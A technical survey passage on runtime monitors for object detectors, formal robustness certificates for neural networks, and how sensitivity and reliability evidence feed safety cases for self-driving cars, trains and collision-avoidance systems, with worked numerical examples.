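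Yatbaz and colleagues count a frame as a failure if a road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side has no matching detection within 3 metres. In their test set, 15.25% of frames were failures. Their monitor uses features from four frames covering 1.5 seconds, which raised the AUROC from 0.686 for a single frame to 0.704. At a threshold that catches 95% of failures, the share of good frames wrongly flagged fell from 81.8% to 75.9%.

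That is still too many false alarms for the monitor to be useful as an alarm. In 1,000 frames, it would raise about 145 real alarms and 643 false ones. Only 18% of the flagged frames would contain a missed object, compared with 15% of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

The detector's highest confidence score in a frame did worse than chance at finding failures, with an AUROC of 0.436. This score describes only one detected object, so it is a poor guide to whether the detector missed another. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include at least one with a very high score.

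Becker and colleagues applied 17 artificial degradations, such as noise, blur and fog, to photographs of people and measured a detector's recall and false detections at every confidence threshold. They then trained a monitor to estimate these measurements from a single image. Every image with the same degradation had the same training target, so the monitor estimates the detector's average performance in such conditions, not whether the detector missed someone in that particular image.

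Using the estimate to adjust the confidence threshold raised the average F1 score across conditions to 0.660, from 0.641 with a threshold chosen on clean images. The best threshold for each condition gave 0.662. Using one lower threshold in all conditions reached 0.654, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require a monitor. Adjusting the threshold with the estimate increased recall from 51.2% to 56.6%, but it also raised the number of false detections per image from 0.148 to 0.327.

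The monitor's estimates were less reliable for guaranteeing a limit on errors. When Becker and colleagues used them to keep false detections below 0.1 per image, the detector exceeded that limit in about 10 of 18 conditions. Calibrating the monitor on labelled images fixed this in their test, but they note that the fix may not hold under conditions they didn't include.

### Sensitivity across distance, light and weather

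No published study appears to measure a detector's input sensitivity across distances, light levels and weather and compare the results with the objects the detector missed. Yang and colleagues come closest, but they perturbed internal features and compared whole datasets. Becker and colleagues measured performance under different conditions, but not sensitivity. The haze experiment in the section on training measured Jacobian norms and accuracy, but didn't test whether one predicted the other across conditions.

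*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a detector's robustness against adversarial attacks was largely unrelated to the density of the point cloud. Although distant objects return fewer points, this result doesn't imply that sensitivity is the same at every distance.

For cameras, sensitivity could be lowest where the detector is worst. Because of saturation, the gradient of a confidence score p can contain the factor p(1 − p), as in the previous section. This factor is 0.0099 for both a nearby pedestrian with a score of 0.99 and a distant one with a score of 0.01, but 0.25 for one in between with a score of 0.5. A map of this gradient would show both the nearest and the furthest pedestrians as stable, although the detector misses the furthest ones. Using the gradient of the raw scores would avoid this effect.

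A direct test could take the following steps:

1. Fix the definition of sensitivity in advance. For example, apply the same mild changes to each frame and record how much they alter the highest raw score among the candidates around each labelled pedestrian, including pedestrians whom the detector misses.
2. Collect labelled frames for every combination of conditions. Four distances, three light levels and three kinds of weather make 36 combinations. Estimating a miss rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 different pedestrians per combination, or about 16,400 in total.
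3. Measure sensitivity on one half of the pedestrians and the miss rate on the other half, and check whether the conditions with higher sensitivity also have more misses.
4. Repeat the comparison among conditions with similar distance and average confidence. Distant pedestrians are small, which could make them both more sensitive and easier to miss without either causing the other.
5. Test the same relationship, without refitting it, on a different camera, city and detector.

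The labels in the first step let the tester locate pedestrians the detector missed, but a deployed monitor wouldn't have labels. A second version of the test would therefore have to calculate sensitivity from the detector's output alone. It should include frames in which the detector reports nothing, because leaving them out would exclude some of the most dangerous failures from the test.

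## Verified regions of input space

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's output cannot change in a stated way under any perturbation of an input up to a stated size. Most certificates do not prove that the output is correct. A certificate covers untested inputs near the original, whereas a gradient describes the network at one input and a test with altered images covers only the images tried. Verification tools can now certify networks against very small changes to images, and engineers can check every point on a grid when a system has only a few inputs.

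### From a gradient to a region

Suppose a network has a single input x, and its margin at x is

margin = 3 − x − 49 × max(0, x − 0.1).

At x = 0 the margin is 3 and falls at a rate of 1. At x = 0.1 a ReLU unit switches on and makes the margin fall at a rate of 50, so the margin reaches zero at about x = 0.158. Extrapolating from the gradient at x = 0 would put the class change at x = 3, because the unit has no effect there.

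A proof needs an upper limit on the slope across the whole region, which is what a Lipschitz constant L provides. The earlier bound on the distance to a change of class becomes a certificate when L replaces the Jacobian norm. Its factor of √2 comes from the gap between two logits, which is 1 times one logit plus −1 times the other. This pair of multipliers has length √(1² + 1²) = √2, so an input change of length r, which moves the list of logits by at most Lr, changes the gap by at most √2 × Lr. The label therefore cannot flip if

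margin > √2 × L × r.

With a margin of 3 and L = 10, this holds for any r below 3/(√2 × 10), or about 0.21. In a photograph with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that length could alter one value by 0.21, or every value by 0.00055, about a seventh of one of the 255 brightness steps.

The bound L only has to hold within the region being certified. In the example with one input, the margin is 3 and the slope is never steeper than 1 within 0.1 of the starting point, so the class can't change within that distance. Extending the region any further raises the limit on the slope to 50, which guarantees stability only up to 3/50 = 0.06. The best certificate from this method is therefore 0.1, although the class doesn't change until 0.158.

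A certified radius is a lower limit on the true distance, and a loose value of L can make it too small to be useful. The conformal certificate in the section on single inputs avoids this by replacing L with measurements on calibration images, but its guarantee is only statistical.

### Interval bound propagation

A verifier can also follow the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Interval bound propagation does this by recording the lowest and highest value each unit can take.

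Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its score is h₁ − h₂, and a positive score means class A. At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the calculation is as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. The score is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

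The score stays positive, which proves that the network assigns class A to every input in the square. If each input can change by 0.3, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.1, so the lower limit on the score is −0.2 and the proof fails. But the network is stable in this larger square, where its lowest score is 0.4. The proof fails because the method combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.3. The method can prove stability only for changes below 0.25, although the true limit is 0.5. In deep networks, such errors build up from layer to layer.

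Tighter methods, such as CROWN, track how each unit depends on the inputs. When both units are on, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so its exact minimum is easy to find. When a unit could be on or off, CROWN bounds it above and below with straight lines.

If the result is still inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and tries to prove each one. The number of cases can double with each unit it splits on, so the verifier sometimes runs out of time without an answer.

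### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 verification tools on 3,373 problems in the annual competition's main track. For each problem, a tool can prove the stated property, find a counterexample or leave the question undecided. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound.

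| Networks | Input numbers | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 8 minutes |
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 5 minutes |
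| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |

The collision-avoidance networks have only 300 units each. Researchers once needed days to solve some of the problems for these networks, but α,β-CROWN often solved them in about two seconds. Size alone does not make a proof impossible, since VGG-16 has 138 million parameters. The 18 VGG-16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing every pixel.

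The YOLOv2 network is much smaller than the original detector and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. It produces five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in total. The property to verify is that at least one box keeps detecting the same object, with a confidence above a threshold, under any perturbation up to a fixed size, which the benchmark's description doesn't give. The property concerns the raw boxes, so a proof doesn't cover non-maximum suppression.

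Training a network to be provably stable under larger changes lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The standard-width network for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and was both correct and provably stable on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 6.6% of the images undecided at 2/255 and 1.3% at 8/255.

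A certificate also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool in two months, came second and made no such errors.

But the organisers usually can't tell that a proof is false unless another tool finds a counterexample. On a set of 200 vision transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool proved 123. The set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check it with a second tool or use a verifier whose proofs other software can check.

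### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for large networks without propagating bounds through their layers. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class.

Suppose the original network gives class A on a share p of noisy copies, where p is above one half and the noise has standard deviation σ. When the input moves, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the share that gives A changes gradually. It falls fastest if all the copies that give A lie on one side of a flat boundary. The distance from the input to that boundary is then σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. A shorter move leaves A with more than half of the copies, so

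certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. In practice p is a cautious estimate from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

More noise increases σ but usually lowers p, because noisier images are harder for the network to classify. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network's prediction can still change within the certified radius, so a system has the guarantee only if it runs the smoothed version, which requires many evaluations per image.

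### Proofs about runway boxes

A certificate for an object detector has to bound how far its predicted boxes can move. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *VerifIoU*, does this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An existing verifier first calculates a range for each of the four box coordinates under every allowed change to the image. Using these ranges, the paper's method then finds the lowest possible intersection over union between the predicted box and the true runway box.

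Interval arithmetic is a poor way to do the second step because it combines extreme values that cannot occur together. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and each edge of the predicted box can lie up to one pixel inside the true edge. The smallest possible intersection is 8 × 8 = 64, and the largest possible area of the predicted box is 100. Interval arithmetic combines these to get a union of 100 + 100 − 64 = 136 and an overlap of only 64/136 ≈ 0.47, even though a predicted box with an area of 100 would also have an intersection of 100.

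Cohen and colleagues show that the overlap grows as a coordinate moves towards its true value, whatever the other coordinates are, so the worst case has every coordinate at one end of its range. In this example, the worst case is the 8 by 8 box, with an overlap of 0.64.

They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, each 256 by 256 pixels. The table gives the share of images for which they proved an overlap of at least 0.5, using CROWN for the coordinate ranges.

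| Change to the image | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255, and a brightness change of 0.008 is about two levels. Brightness changes are easier to certify than noise because they shift every pixel by the same single amount, while noise can change 196,608 numbers independently. When Cohen and colleagues used plain interval bound propagation for the coordinate ranges, they could not prove any box stable. Finding the worst overlap took negligible time compared with calculating the ranges.

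The proofs also became harder as the runway got further away. In a distant view from one landing approach, a brightness change of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed overlap to 0.34. This is at least partly because distant runways have smaller boxes. Moving a box sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap to 0.93 if the box is 27 pixels wide, but to 0.78 if it is 8 pixels wide.

This certificate establishes more than stability, because it compares the predicted box with the true one. It requires a labelled image and assumes that the disturbance doesn't move the runway. The network is much simpler than most detectors, with three convolutional layers and a single output box, so it needs no confidence threshold or non-maximum suppression.

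A landing system would need proofs for its other networks too. Cohen and colleagues considered adding a network that locates key points on the runway within the box. In a companion test, all the handwritten-digit boxes were stable under noise of 0.0002, but another team had certified the key-point network on all its images only up to 0.00000001. The combined system's guarantee can't exceed the smaller noise level.

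### Objects that vanish from a full-size detector

Exact methods do not yet scale to the detectors in common use. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO network with 640 by 640 pixel images. They instead use a statistical guarantee that the final list of boxes still includes one with the right class and enough overlap with the true object. This guarantee covers both the original network and its non-maximum suppression.

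Their method has three steps:

1. Run the detector on thousands of randomly perturbed copies of an image, and find a range for every output number that contains all the results.
2. Prove that the object survives for every combination of outputs within those ranges. At least one box must always have the right class, a high enough confidence and enough overlap with the object. Any box that could replace it during non-maximum suppression must also overlap the object enough.
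3. If this fails for some combination of outputs, use more samples to estimate whether a perturbed image could come close to producing it. If not, remove that combination and its surroundings from the range and try again.

The ranges in step 1 cover thousands of outputs. To keep the number of samples manageable, Liu and colleagues use one set of samples to fix the ranges' relative widths and another to estimate only a single scaling factor. If more than 1% of perturbations produced outputs outside the final ranges, the chance that 5,000 independent samples would include none of them is at most 0.99^5000, or about 10⁻²².

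With 37,000 samples and one round of refinement, the method can show with 98% confidence that at most 2% of random perturbations make the network miss the object. Liu and colleagues applied it to eight YOLO networks and 100 photographs containing more than 520 objects, with changes of up to 1/255 or 2/255 per pixel value. With larger changes, they found counterexamples after very few samples. Their method was 4 to 10 times as fast as a sampling method that gave a weaker guarantee.

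The results were checked with a million random perturbations. For each network, at least 98.6% of the detections that the method had certified survived all of them. The method had certified between 85% and 97% of the detections that survived.

This is good evidence about random noise but not about deliberate attacks, because random changes to so many pixel values are very unlikely to come near the worst case. On average, the overlap that Liu and colleagues certified differed by 0.39 to 0.53 from the worst overlap a PGD attack found.

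A 2% limit is also high for a safety function, because at 30 frames per second it would allow an object to vanish from about 36 frames a minute. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about 38 million samples per image for the first step alone, according to Liu and colleagues' formula. Even 37,000 runs per image are too many for a monitor in a moving car, so the method is better suited to testing before deployment.

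### Safe regions as runtime guards

A collection of certificates could serve as a map of where a network is reliable. In guidance from the University of York's SAFESCAD project, Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a way to build one with DeepSafe, a method from 2018:

1. Group similar data points into clusters that each contain only one label.
2. Use a verifier to find the largest distance from each cluster's centre within which the network's answer provably stays the same.
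3. Store the centre, distance and label as a safe region.

A runtime monitor would measure how far a new input is from the stored centres. If the input falls inside a region, the network's answer is the one proven for that region. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using the regions as guards or giving them to a safety controller in a searchable form. They expect regions based on clusters to be larger than those around single data points, but do not report how much of a network's input space such regions cover.

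The verified property can be narrower than complete stability. Grese and Pasareanu give the example of a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. A targeted proof could show that the network never confuses two particular classes within a region, even if other labels can change. This allows a larger region when only some errors are dangerous. They also describe a verified form of input sensitivity, the smallest change to one input, such as a sensor reading, that changes the answer. Measuring increases and decreases separately can reveal a bias in one direction.

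The verifier proves only that the network's answer is constant within a region. Calling the region "safe" also requires assuming that the cluster's label is correct for every input in it. An input outside all the regions isn't necessarily unsafe. The verifier may have found a counterexample there, run out of time or not been run on that part of the input space. A guard that rejects everything outside the regions may therefore reject most of the inputs the system receives.

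### Covering the whole space for collision avoidance

When a network has only a few inputs, it is possible to verify its whole input space. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. A table already contains the correct advice, but it needs at least 4 gigabytes, and a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes. A neural network can store most of the table in far less space, with some errors.

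A safety net removes those errors as follows:

1. Train networks to reproduce the table.
2. Run them on every entry in the table.
3. Store each entry that they get wrong, with the correct advice, in a small lookup table.
4. In use, round the current situation to the nearest entry and check the lookup table first. If the entry isn't there, use the network's answer.

| | Turning advice | Climbing advice |
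|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system agrees with the original table on every entry, however sensitive the networks are. A less accurate network only makes the lookup table larger. For climbing advice, the networks get roughly 810,000 of 36.5 million entries wrong, and storing those errors takes up more than 99% of the memory.

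The guarantee covers the entries but not the situations between them. If the 41 entries for the other aircraft's bearing are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For situations between entries, the original systems interpolate instead of rounding, so the safety net can give different advice from theirs.

An earlier safety net, from 2021, did cover the space between entries. Its designers divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes and used verifiers to check the network throughout each one. They stored the original table's advice for every box they could not verify.

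Real systems would also be larger. Christensen and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second in the turning system. They estimate that one part of the full problem would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 in their version.

### Why camera images are different

The number of regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, as does the number of cells in the theoretical bounds. If each input value runs from 0 to 1 and a verified region extends 0.1 in each direction from its centre, covering a space of three input values takes 5³ = 125 regions. For 150,528 pixel values, the number of regions has more than 105,000 digits.

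Realistic photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but even if they varied in only 20 independent ways, covering them would take 5²⁰ regions, or about 95 trillion. The runway proofs also suggest that assuming each region covers a change of 0.1 in every pixel value is far too optimistic. No table gives the correct answer for every possible photograph, so an engineer couldn't list a detector's errors as Christensen and colleagues did.

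One way to reduce the number of inputs is to verify a realistic change directly. A problem set in the competition joins a digit classifier to a second network that slants the handwriting, with a few numbers controlling the effect. Several tools decided all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for eight. The proofs cover much larger changes than pixel noise, but only changes the second network can produce, and these may not match real handwriting.

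Another set of 100 problems concerns movements of a camera in a room. The best tools proved 93 and found counterexamples for six. The movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, so a robot would leave such a region almost as soon as it moved.

### Certificates on shifted data

Regions verified before a network is used stay fixed when the data change. An engineer can compute a new certificate for each new image, but fewer images may qualify for one. The conformal certificate, for example, covered far fewer corrupted images than clean ones.

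When a shifted image qualifies for a certificate, the certificate is still mathematically valid, but the network's answer may be wrong, for example because it relies on a shortcut. A high certification rate on new data is therefore not evidence of high accuracy. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only answers that are both correct and provably stable, but measuring it requires labels for the new data.

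A certified radius can grow as inputs become less familiar, so a large radius does not show that an input is familiar. Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that, where inputs can grow without limit, a ReLU network's margin can keep growing too, while its Lipschitz constant stays the same. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, a margin of 200 far from the training data gives a certified radius of about 14, compared with 0.21 for a margin of 3 near the data.

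The runway and collision-avoidance proofs establish that the networks' answers are correct, because people knew the right answer throughout the regions checked. For most networks, people know the right answer only at labelled examples, and no verifier can check their assumption that it also holds in the surrounding region. The proofs guarantee nothing outside the verified regions. How much that matters depends partly on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use.

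## Using sensitivity evidence in a safety case

A safety case breaks a top claim, such as "this detector is safe for use in this car", into smaller and smaller claims until a test result, a proof or a document can support each one directly. Sensitivity evidence can support some of these smaller claims, but it cannot support the top claim on its own, because safety also depends on how often the network fails in use and what the rest of the system does when it fails.

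### A safety case for a stop-sign detector

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a method called AMLAS for building such arguments. Their example is an object detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The method has six stages:

1. Scope: describe the component and its surroundings, and state which of the car's safety requirements it has to meet.
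2. Requirements: turn these into requirements that engineers can test on a network.
3. Data: show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. Learning: train candidate networks and choose one, recording the reasons.
5. Verification: test the network on data that its developers have not used, and prove properties of it where possible.
6. Deployment: test the network on the car's own hardware and monitor it in use.

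In the first stage, Paterson and colleagues set three requirements. When a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. It must have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a nonexistent sign, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

In the second stage, these limits become a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A robustness requirement adds that the detector must reach the same figure across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. The resulting argument looks roughly like this:

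- Top claim: the detector meets its safety requirements in the stated environment.
  - The network meets the performance requirement. Evidence: results on independent test images.
  - The network meets the robustness requirement. Evidence: results in fog, rain and glare, and any proofs.
  - The two requirements capture the three original limits. Evidence: expert review or simulation.
  - The network still works once it is in the car. Evidence: tests on the car's hardware, and monitoring.

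The third sub-claim is easy to overlook. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, so a value of 0.90 does not by itself show that any of the three limits is met. A fact that would invalidate an argument in this way is called a defeater.

### Where sensitivity could enter the argument

In the fourth stage, engineers could use a sensitivity measure to choose between models that are otherwise equally good. Training is partly random, so Paterson and colleagues expect several candidates to meet every requirement. They pick one with a good balance between missed and false signs.

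Sensitivity evidence could also guide testing. The six conditions in the robustness requirement have 1,728 possible combinations, too many to test equally thoroughly. Testers could measure how much small input changes alter the detector's scores on unlabelled images from each combination, then label more images from the combinations where the scores change most.

A robustness sub-claim can use sensitivity more directly. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, testers can increase the density of simulated fog until mean average precision falls below 0.90. The argument must also show that real fog in the area of use is no denser than this and that the simulated fog resembles real fog. Paterson and colleagues warn that proofs about small pixel changes are mathematically convenient but may not be meaningful for safety.

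In the last stage, a runtime monitor could use the network's sensitivity to small input changes to determine when the car should switch to another component or a more cautious mode.

If a safety case uses sensitivity to choose models or raise alarms, it needs an extra sub-claim that higher sensitivity goes with more errors for this kind of network in these conditions. Engineers can't assume this, because on some datasets the more stable networks were less accurate.

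### From missed frames to crashes

Even a well-measured error rate is of little use for estimating harm until someone works out which errors cause crashes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a published safety-case template that has no argument connecting its top claim, of at most 89 crashes per million miles, to a low-level claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images.

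They connect such claims by multiplying three quantities:

crash rate from detection errors = how often the risky situation occurs × chance of a hazardous series of errors × chance that the series ends in a crash.

Their worked example is a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a LiDAR detector that processes ten frames per second:

1. Physics and simulation show that losing 0.48 seconds of braking at the worst moment can cause a crash. This is 5 frames.
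2. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames.
3. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is at most 0.0000115 in ordinary scenes and 0.00206 in crowded ones.
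5. Weighting the two by how common such scenes are gives a limit of about 0.0001 per approach. Salay and colleagues cautiously assume that every such series ends in a crash.

At the assumed rate of one approach every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h, the limit would allow a crash about every 125 hours, although it sounds very small when expressed as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the limit, even though the measured miss rate was lower there, because the estimate for them is based on only 67 frames and is very uncertain. Labelling more crowded frames could reduce the limit considerably without any change to the detector.

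The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Salay and colleagues say it is unsuitable for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognises 1 car in 1,000, its average miss rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a hazardous series becomes at least 0.001, ten times the limit they calculated.

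Low sensitivity can make this problem worse. Suppose two detectors both miss 5% of frames. One flickers, so its misses are scattered independently over all cars, and fewer than one approach in two million contains 14 misses. The other gives stable answers and misses 5% of cars throughout the approach, so one approach in 20 is hazardous. The stable detector is far more dangerous, although it would score the same as the other on a test of single frames and better on a test of stability.

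### Adding up failure rates by region

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use robustness evidence to estimate a failure rate, meaning the probability that a network misclassifies the next input it receives in use. Their model has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label. The smallest distance between two differently labelled examples in the data sets the maximum size.
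2. Estimate how often inputs in use will fall in each cell. These weights form the operational profile.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its weight, and add up the results.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has only three cells, much larger than those that Dong and colleagues use:

| Conditions | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution |
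|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Fog at night | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00299 |

The overall failure rate is about 0.003, and two-thirds of it comes from the rarest cell. Halving the failure rate on clear days would reduce the total by only 1.5%, while halving it in fog would reduce it by a third. If fog at night turned out to be twice as common, and clear days correspondingly less common, the total would rise to 0.005 without any change to the network.

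The third step resembles a sensitivity test, but Dong and colleagues compare the network's answers with the correct label instead of its original answer, because stable answers can be wrong. If the traffic-sign classifier gave stable wrong answers in fog, a test that counted only label changes could put that cell's failure rate near zero. The total would then appear to be 0.001, a third of its true value.

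Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions. Two of them concern the correct labels and appear together in the table's first row.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates the classes, and the data reveal it, so each small cell has one correct label | New data may contain closer pairs |
| The data represent the operational profile | Developers often collect equal numbers of each class, and use can change |
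| In every cell, the network does better than random guessing | The network may be consistently wrong in some regions |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Light and weather change images in particular ways |
| The weights and failure rates are independent unknowns | Dong and colleagues adopt this for convenience and say it is hard to justify |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The estimated profile may contain larger errors |

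The assumption about random guessing matters most for cells with no labelled examples. In those cells, Dong and colleagues treat the network's most common answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no failures.

Their results on three artificial datasets are consistent with this problem. Each dataset consists of points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 or 250,000 cells.

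| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test data represent the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the failure rate. The model's estimate is lower than this error rate in every case, and the gap is largest for the sparse data, where more cells are likely to be empty. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the networks' robustness. The 97.5% upper limit for the sparse data is also 0.83%, so it includes almost no allowance for wrongly labelled cells.

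### Case studies on images and robots

Photographs would need far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers to estimate how common images like it are. They then tested a random sample of small regions and took a weighted average of the results. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate but raised the error rate on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3%. The method tests each image with random changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel value, so which network is better depends on whether images in use contain that much noise.

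They also studied a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipes. They first traced how a misclassification could lead to erratic navigation and a collision. They then used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to derive a limit for the network from the vehicle's safety target. They recommend basing the target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that such data may be lacking. Adversarial training again lowered the estimated failure rate, but mean average precision on test data fell from 0.917 to 0.854.

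The result was different for a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and its average precision on one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss this large can make the robot less reliable. In both robot studies, their reliability model covers only classification. They leave box position, detection timing and object tracking to future work, so a low estimated probability of failure doesn't show that the detector will find an object in time.

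### Obstacle detection on railways

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops a different statistical method for driverless freight trains, whose cameras have to detect obstacles on the track. The method groups images by how the network processes them rather than by distance alone. Each group contains particular types of obstacle, and the network classifies the images in a group either all correctly or all incorrectly.

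*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, in which two obstacle images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing. The output's derivative is zero in the directions such a path follows, so sensitivity determines which images belong together. Engineers still have to test whether the network is right about them.

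Testers draw labelled obstacle images at random until every known group has appeared. Working out how many images this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem. For three groups with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, it takes about 101 images on average, mostly because the rarest group alone takes an average of 100 to appear.

The testers then suppose that there is an unknown group of images in which the network misses every obstacle. The more images they draw without finding this group, the rarer it must be. Peleska and colleagues add an estimate of the group's probability to the known failure rate.

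This allowance for unknown failures is an advantage over the model of Dong and colleagues, which can label an untested cell with the network's own answer. But it still requires large samples, because an unknown group that contains one obstacle in a million takes a million images on average to appear.

Gleirscher and colleagues reduce the failure rate by combining several detectors. Each module contains a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and the train has three modules. It brakes if any of them reports an obstacle. Suppose each of the six detectors misses 4% of obstacles independently, and an obstacle or a spell of poor camera data occurs twice a day:

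- One module fails with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, which gives about 0.00013 failures per hour. (The paper prints 0.00006, which doesn't match its own formula.)
- All three fail together with probability 0.0016³, which gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour. The target is 10⁻⁷.

The calculation depends almost entirely on the detectors failing independently. If all six missed the same 1 obstacle in 10,000, the failure rate would be at least 83 times the target. Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by testing whether the two kinds of detector rely on the same pixels. This test could reveal some shared weaknesses, but detectors that use different parts of an image can still both miss a dark object at dusk.

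### The number of tests without a failure

If a network fails with probability p on each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes that would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were p:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure rate of 0.001, this means 2,995 tests without a failure. Allowing for one failure raises the number to about 4.7/p.

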